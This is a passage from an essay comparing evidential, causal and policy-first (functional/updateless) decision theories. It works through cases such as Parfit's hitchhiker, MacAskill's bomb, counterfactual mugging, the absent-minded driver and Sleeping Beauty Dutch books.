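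So the two agents still disagree after they have rewritten themselves. The evidential agent now ranks policies using everything she knew by Wednesday and ignores anything she learns later. The LessWrong question of what it means for a problem to have "already started" therefore has a different answer for each agent. For a causal agent, a problem has started once she can no longer influence the prediction, and for an evidential agent, once she has learned the fact that the prediction concerns or responds to.

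### One general commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied invites readers to make such a blanket commitment now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Schmied calls this "the great commitment" and regards it as good by definition. On Schmied's account, someone who makes it will act just as functional decision theory recommends, without having to believe that paying the mugger is rational. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

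The principle that one should commit to whatever it is good to commit to is trivially true and doesn't specify which commitments are good. To work out whether a good commitment would cover the mugger's case, one has to decide which earlier standpoint to judge from and which probabilities to use. Schmied leaves such questions to research in commitment theory, so the proposal faces the same difficulties with initial probabilities that policy-first theorists do.

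The wording also covers commitments that an evidential agent wouldn't make. If she already knows that a coin landed tails, committing to pay might once have benefited her, but her rule gives her no reason to commit now. Schmied argues that hardly anyone has been predicting people closely enough for forecasts made before the commitment to matter. That is plausible for human beings, but it concerns what a causal agent can no longer influence and doesn't help with facts that an evidential agent already knows.

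Schmied thinks a reader can bind herself simply by deciding to, and compares the commitment to telling oneself to get up early the next day. A person might become so attached to keeping her past self's commitments that she would do so even if the consequences were terrible, though Schmied accepts that how far people can go is an empirical question. This kind of binding relies on strength of will, so the agent can still take the thousand when she sees the million. If she leaves the thousand, she is acting against the evidential rule.

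Schmied doesn't claim otherwise. When a reader asked whether the commitment might be a special case of evidential decision theory, Schmied said it wouldn't be, because whether to update is a separate question from whether to reason evidentially or causally. Schmied prefers an updateless form of evidential decision theory to the commitment framing, and offers the framing mainly to help people who find policy-first recommendations absurd accept them in practice.

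Suppose someone first hears of the great commitment on Tuesday, when she can already see that the box in front of her is full. Under the evidential rule, she should commit herself only for the future, because a commitment that also covered this box would cost her $1,000. Under the policy-first view, she should leave the $1,000 whether or not she has ever made a commitment.

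## Whether a choice should be judged before or after the agent learns

An agent who sees the million without having committed herself beforehand still has to decide whether to take the thousand too. An evidential theorist judges that act by itself, in light of what the agent knows when she acts. We could also judge the policy it belongs to, the disposition it comes from, or how well the agent fares over her whole life. The traveller who has reached town is a good test of whether it matters which of these we judge, because people who disagree about her last act agree about nearly everything else.

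Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, says that both sides of the dispute over Parfit's hitchhiker agree that it is better to be the sort of person who pays. They also agree that anyone still in the desert who can commit to paying, or turn herself into someone who will pay, should do so. As far as Carlsmith can tell, they disagree only about whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that follows from a disposition worth having.

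### The traveller at the cash machine

Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him so irrational that threats don't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not. On this view, a traveller who has made herself trustworthy to get a ride out of danger will pay the driver in town, but paying is still the worse option once she is safe.

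Gauthier argued instead that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, so the traveller is rational to pay. He later added that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The traveller meets this condition because without her plan to pay she would still be in the desert.

The test gives a different verdict on a failed threat. In Carlsmith's Deterrence case, an agent has a button that will destroy the world. Aliens want to enslave humanity, but they will stay away if they predict that she would press it in response to an invasion. They predict that she wouldn't, and invade. She thinks slavery is better than death, so pressing the button would leave her worse off than if she had never planned to press it. By Gauthier's later test she shouldn't press, while a policy-first agent should, if a policy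 of pressing was likely enough to keep the aliens away. Paying the counterfactual mugger also fails the test.

McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because she settled on it, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. This gives the traveller a reason to pay if she decided in the desert that she would. If she was unconscious during the ride and learns about the driver's prediction only at the cash machine, she has no plan to carry out and therefore no such reason, but under Meacham's rule she should still pay.

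Brian Hedden's view, time-slice rationality, implies the opposite. It makes two claims, which Lenman quotes in *Reasons without Humans*. The first is that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, meaning they concern how an agent should be at a single time. The second is that an agent's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. So the traveller should treat the plan she made in the desert like a stranger's plan for her. It may contain good advice, but having made it gives her no special reason to follow it. If she cares only about her life and her money, she should keep the money.

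A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* raises the difficulty that people pursue goals over years. A student who wants a degree, for example, has to choose a subject and then stick with it. Hedden thinks that requirements on the student at each moment can explain this. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement, to fill in the details of one's partial plans, does extend over time. Even if that is right, it doesn't help the traveller much, because her plan isn't missing any details and she has to decide whether to drop it.

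Hedden's first claim is also more compatible with the policy-first view than it seems. According to the abstract of *Time-slice rationality*, he wants to replace conditionalisation with a rule about what an agent should believe given her current evidence. One such rule is to start from an ur-prior and condition it on everything she now knows. A policy-first agent can use the same ur-prior to work out the best policy, then use her evidence to see which part of the policy applies. Neither procedure uses her past beliefs. For her, judging a choice "before learning" means judging it on less evidence, rather than at an earlier time, so she can accept that rationality concerns her at a single time and still pay.

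### An agent who can see the bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives the most forceful case for judging an act by what the agent knows when she chooses. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put a bomb in Left if and only if he predicted that she would take Right. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see a bomb in Left, and she will slowly burn to death if she takes that box. She will never meet another agent, and no one will predict her choices again.

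MacAskill points out that causal and evidential agents take Right, while functional decision theory recommends Left. If the agent's decision function returned "Left", the predictor's simulation of her would have returned it too, so the predictor would have put no bomb in the Left box and she could have taken it for free.

The policy of taking Left really does look better before she sees the boxes. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing $10 million. If she finds no bomb, she takes Left for nothing, so her policies differ only in what she does when she sees one:

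| How often the predictor errs | Expected cost of planning to take Left | Expected cost of planning to take Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 100 | $100,000 | $99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | Less than a trillionth of a cent | $100 |

A policy-first agent takes Left only because this predictor is so accurate, and she would take Right with an ordinary one. At its error rate, planning to take Left is better unless death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

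MacAskill's objection relies on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act would get her should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected value for this, because she already knows the utility of each act.

Guaranteed Payoffs also requires an agent to take both transparent boxes and to refuse to pay once she is in town, so policy-first theorists already reject it in less alarming cases. They can argue that it rules out some good deals. Suppose a predictor offers an unenforceable bet on a fair coin, his $2 against an agent's $1. If she wins, he will pay only if he foresees that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay whenever she loses, so she never collects when she wins. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents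 per bet on average.

A reader argued to Carlsmith that a traveller who has bound herself doesn't violate the principle, because she no longer has a decision to make in town. He agreed about commitments that remove the choice, but noted that keeping a promise is usually still a choice. A policy-first agent in front of the bomb hasn't bound herself, so she can't use this defence.

### Whether the rarity of the case matters

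In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a blackmail case to object to functional decision theory on similar grounds. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. Functional decision theory tells her to refuse, for the same reason as in Soares and Fallenstein's case. Schwarz replies that she already faces the threat and can't choose not to face it. He admits that this isn't much of an argument, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

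Schwarz also questions whether agents who follow functional decision theory really do better. If we compare people who face the same threat, or who see the same boxes, causal agents end up with more. Functional agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into a bad situation. Schwarz accepts that counting this can be reasonable, for example for an engineer who wants to build an agent that scores well over its lifetime. But which agent the engineer should build depends on the environment, since someone might offer terrible options to functional agents and excellent ones to causal agents. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent who cares about other people. A vengeful causal agent can also deter blackmailers, because she would rather ruin them than pay.

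In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing, even miserably. The theory therefore recommends that he have children. This can't be good advice from the engineer's standpoint, because the man's own disposition has no effect on whether he was born.

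Defenders of functional decision theory have answered MacAskill. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* addresses his objection about guaranteed payoffs. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares the predictor to someone who works out that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42 and who therefore computes the same function as the calculator.

The policy-first side can add that agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. Among a trillion trillion of them, we should expect one to burn to death and the others to save $100 each. This is a good reason to want the policy. But the agent in MacAskill's case already knows she is the exception, and she doesn't benefit from what the others save.

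A defender could question whether she knows this. The predictor used a simulation, and he had to show the simulated agent a bomb to find out how she would respond to one. If she is disposed to take Left, the simulated agent always sees a bomb, but the real agent sees one only once in a trillion trillion cases. She should then think that she is probably the simulation, and that taking Left will keep the bomb out of the real agent's box. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply if she is unsure whether she is real. MacAskill could restore the objection by having the predictor study her genes instead of simulating her, or by stipulating that she knows she is real.

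Carlsmith finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive but doesn't think violating it is a decisive objection to a theory. He also warns that one-boxers may be closer to violating it than they think. Suppose the predictor was the agent's great-grandfather, who left Newcomb's two boxes in the attic. She carries only the opaque box downstairs and opens it. She now knows what it held, and the thousand is still in the attic, so under the principle she should go back for it. If the predictor counts going back as taking both boxes, he will have left the opaque box empty. An evidential agent can foresee that she would go back, so she needs someone to lock the attic to stop her.

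### More than one ex ante standard

The ex ante side doesn't always have a single verdict for each case, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Suppose that Newcomb's predictor bases his forecast on the agent's genes. As with Meacham's predictor who acts before the agent is born, one-boxing is then the better policy if we value policies evidentially, and two-boxing is better at any time in her life if we value them causally. But if we take a standpoint before her birth and imagine that she could change her own genes, one-boxing is better causally too.

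A causal agent who is told that her choice was ex ante suboptimal can therefore answer that it was optimal by her own standard at every moment of her life. Cooper and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using the evidential value throughout. They note that it equals the causal value from a standpoint at which all the dependence is causal.

In counterfactual mugging, paying looks best to someone who knows about the offer but not how the coin landed, and the agent was never in that position. The position is even harder to describe in Carlsmith's version, which replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The agent then has to reason as if she didn't know a truth of arithmetic, and it is unclear what else she should treat as unknown.

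### A causal agent who might be a simulation

The simulation in MacAskill's case suggests a way for a causal agent to reach the ex ante verdict without changing her theory of choice. Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates her, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. If she is real, taking one box loses her $1,000. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, she values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues ask whether this works in general.

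The answer depends on how she divides her confidence. In one of their examples, the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads he fills the opaque box at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and fills it if the simulation takes one box. He is therefore right 75% of the time. There are two rules she might use. Under "thirding", her confidence that she is in a given position is proportional to how many times she should expect someone to be in it. The three possible positions are real agent after heads, real agent after tails, and simulation after tails, so she gives each a third. Under "halfing", facing the choice tells her nothing about the coin. Tails keeps its probability of one half, and she splits that evenly between being real and being simulated. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then:

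> Thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $332,667
>
> Halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250

Ex ante, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The difference of $499,000 is the thirding figure multiplied by the expected number of choices, 1.5. Thirding therefore leads to the same choice as the ex ante calculation whatever the prizes are, but halfing does not always do so. If the visible prize were $400,000, one-boxing would still be better ex ante, by $100,000. A causal agent who uses thirding would then take one box, while one who uses halfing would take both.

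In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this for problems in which the only things that depend on the agent's policy are exact copies of her. In these problems, if a causal agent who uses thirding expects to follow the best ex ante policy, no act looks better to her than those it prescribes.

She may also be able to accept worse policies. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate by refusing to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and faces the choice twice. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. The result is worth 3 to Dorothea if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does, but less decisively. Dorothea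 can model this by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each awakening and follows the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding she is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. A causal Dorothea can accept three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Ex ante value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
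| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best of all her policies, and the middle one is the worst. She can accept the worst because, if she expects to follow it, cooperating and defecting look equally good to her. So these beliefs allow a causal agent to choose the best policy but don't ensure that she will.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to problems without literal simulations by letting the agent treat anything that depends on her policy as something she might be. They prove that she can always accept the best policy if two conditions hold. The first is that small changes in her policy smoothly change the behaviour of whatever depends on it. The second is that each choice is an independent random draw once the policies are settled. The first condition fails if a predictor fills the box only for agents who are *certain* to take one box, because even the slightest chance of taking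 both would leave it empty. For some problems with sudden changes like this, they prove that no reasonable way of dividing her confidence among the things she might be makes the best policy acceptable. By "reasonable", they mean that she gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. They also show that the second condition is necessary.

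Carlsmith had already argued that doubt about being a simulation can't rescue causal decision theory. His main objection is that the boxes are worth nothing to a simulated agent who cares only about herself and will be switched off after she chooses. If such an agent is 50% confident that she is simulated and 99% confident that both versions of her will take both boxes, one-boxing is worth $5,000 to her and two-boxing $5,500. Cooper and colleagues assume that the agent cares about the same final payoff wherever she is, so their theorems don't answer this objection. They do more to answer his objection that a predictor need not use a simulation at all.

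### Forgetting and sure losses

Theodora's drug raises a problem that doesn't require a predictor. Like John in the Torture case, a forgetful agent may not know which round she is in. Depending on how she reasons about this, she may now prefer a different choice from the one she planned.

The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, also from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver on her way home passes two exits that look the same, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth this much before she sets out:

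> 4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The value is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3. If she reaches an exit expecting to follow this plan and uses thirding, she is 60% confident that it is the first exit. A causal agent holds her behaviour at the other exit fixed and finds that leaving and driving on are both worth 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

An evidential agent assumes that she will do the same at both exits. If she also uses thirding, she gives extra weight to trips on which she passes the first exit, because she reaches two exits on those trips. She now values the plan at 2 × (4p − 3p²) / (1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53. Judged before she sets out, that plan has an expected payoff of only about 1.28. An evidential agent who uses halfing doesn't have this problem. Every trip includes at least one exit, so she learns nothing new by reaching one and keeps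 to p = 2/3.

A bookmaker can turn such a change of mind into a certain loss. A diachronic Dutch book is a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee that she loses money. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, describes one that he takes from Rachael Briggs. Some scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, and she can't tell the two days apart. They offer her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. With one choice of stakes, the bets are:

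| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday's bet | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| Bet at each awakening | Loses $19 | Wins $6, twice |
| Total if she accepts every bet | Loses $2 | Loses $2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 to anyone who thinks the coin is fair. If Beauty uses thirding, she is two thirds confident of tails when she wakes. If she is also an evidential agent, she takes accepting now to mean accepting at both awakenings. The bet is therefore worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, and she takes it. A causal agent with the same beliefs counts only the $6 from the present bet, so she declines. An evidential agent who uses halfing also declines.

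Beauty can foresee all this on Sunday, but taking the first bet still isn't a mistake. She expects to lose $3.50 on the later bets whether or not she takes the first, and taking it reduces her total expected loss to $2. She would like to stop herself from accepting the later bets.

### DiGiovanni's defence

DiGiovanni thinks Beauty does nothing wrong. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to accepting only the first bet and so avoid losing $2. If she can't, then on waking she has to decide with the beliefs she has now, and they make the second bet a good one. Accepting both bets is bad overall, but it doesn't follow that this decision is mistaken. She should consider how likely each result of the coin toss is and what her choice is evidence for. He sees no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday.

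A critic can reply that if Beauty would commit to ignoring her new beliefs, she doesn't really endorse them. DiGiovanni answers that the evidential rule compares only the available acts. A commitment makes some acts unavailable, so keeping it doesn't conflict with the beliefs she has when she wakes.

DiGiovanni also answers the complaint that evidential agents who use thirding count the same evidence twice. Paul Christiano imagines a 99% reliable calculator reporting that a mathematical statement is true. An agent who began at 50% should now be 99% confident, and Christiano thinks she should bet at those odds. But if many copies of her face the same choice and she cares about all of them equally, she may accept a bet at odds of 99.9%. DiGiovanni sees no objection in principle, because she has two reasons to accept. The statement is probably true, and if it is, more copies will win because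 more of them will have seen this report.

Time-slice theorists have a similar reason not to worry about sure losses. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* mentions someone who trades a banana for an apple and then trades back. She suffers a misfortune over time, but it isn't obvious that she was irrational at any time. Two strangers with different opinions can accept bets that together guarantee a loss, and nobody thinks this makes either of them irrational. If Beauty's Sunday self and her waking self are like two strangers, the Dutch book doesn't show that either is irrational.

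DiGiovanni points out that giving up thirding wouldn't always protect an evidential agent from losing bets either. Vincent Conitzer describes a case where agents with different evidence still make the same decisions, and an evidential agent who uses halfing accepts a losing series of bets. DiGiovanni adds that whether thirding leads to such losses depends on whether an agent reasons evidentially or causally, and on how much she cares about others in her position. He finds it odd that her opinion about a coin should depend on these things.

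His defence makes the evidential theory consistent, but the theory still has some drawbacks. Beauty knows on Sunday that she will lose money if she can't commit in advance, and she would pay to avoid being offered the later bets. DiGiovanni treats this as a result of her situation, while a policy-first theorist thinks a better rule would spare her the loss.

### Which disagreements are about words

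If the traveller has already made herself trustworthy, Parfit and Gauthier disagree mostly about words. Both think she was right to do so and expect her to pay, and they differ only over whether to call the payment rational. Schwarz's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares about which agents do better is also partly verbal. They could agree on how well each agent does once they specify whether they are comparing agents in the same situation or over a lifetime. Some disputes about which policy is best ex ante are partly verbal too, since "ex ante" can refer to evidential or causal value, and to different moments.

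Carlsmith goes too far, though, if he means that nothing else is in dispute. Suppose the traveller reaches the cash machine with no settled disposition and wants advice. Parfit would tell her to keep the money, assuming she cares only about herself, and Meacham would tell her to pay. She can't follow both, so they disagree about more than how to use the word "rational". Carlsmith himself says that in Newcomb's problem we should focus on the choice, not on what we call it.

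The remaining disagreement is whether a possibility the agent has ruled out should still affect what she does. DiGiovanni says that the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", so it shouldn't count. A policy-first agent gives that world the weight it had before she learned the result. DiGiovanni concedes that he can't refute someone who accepts this weighting as a basic principle, and Schwarz says much the same about blackmail. Even if everyone used the same vocabulary, DiGiovanni and Schwarz would still give the agent in front of the bomb different advice from functional decision theorists.
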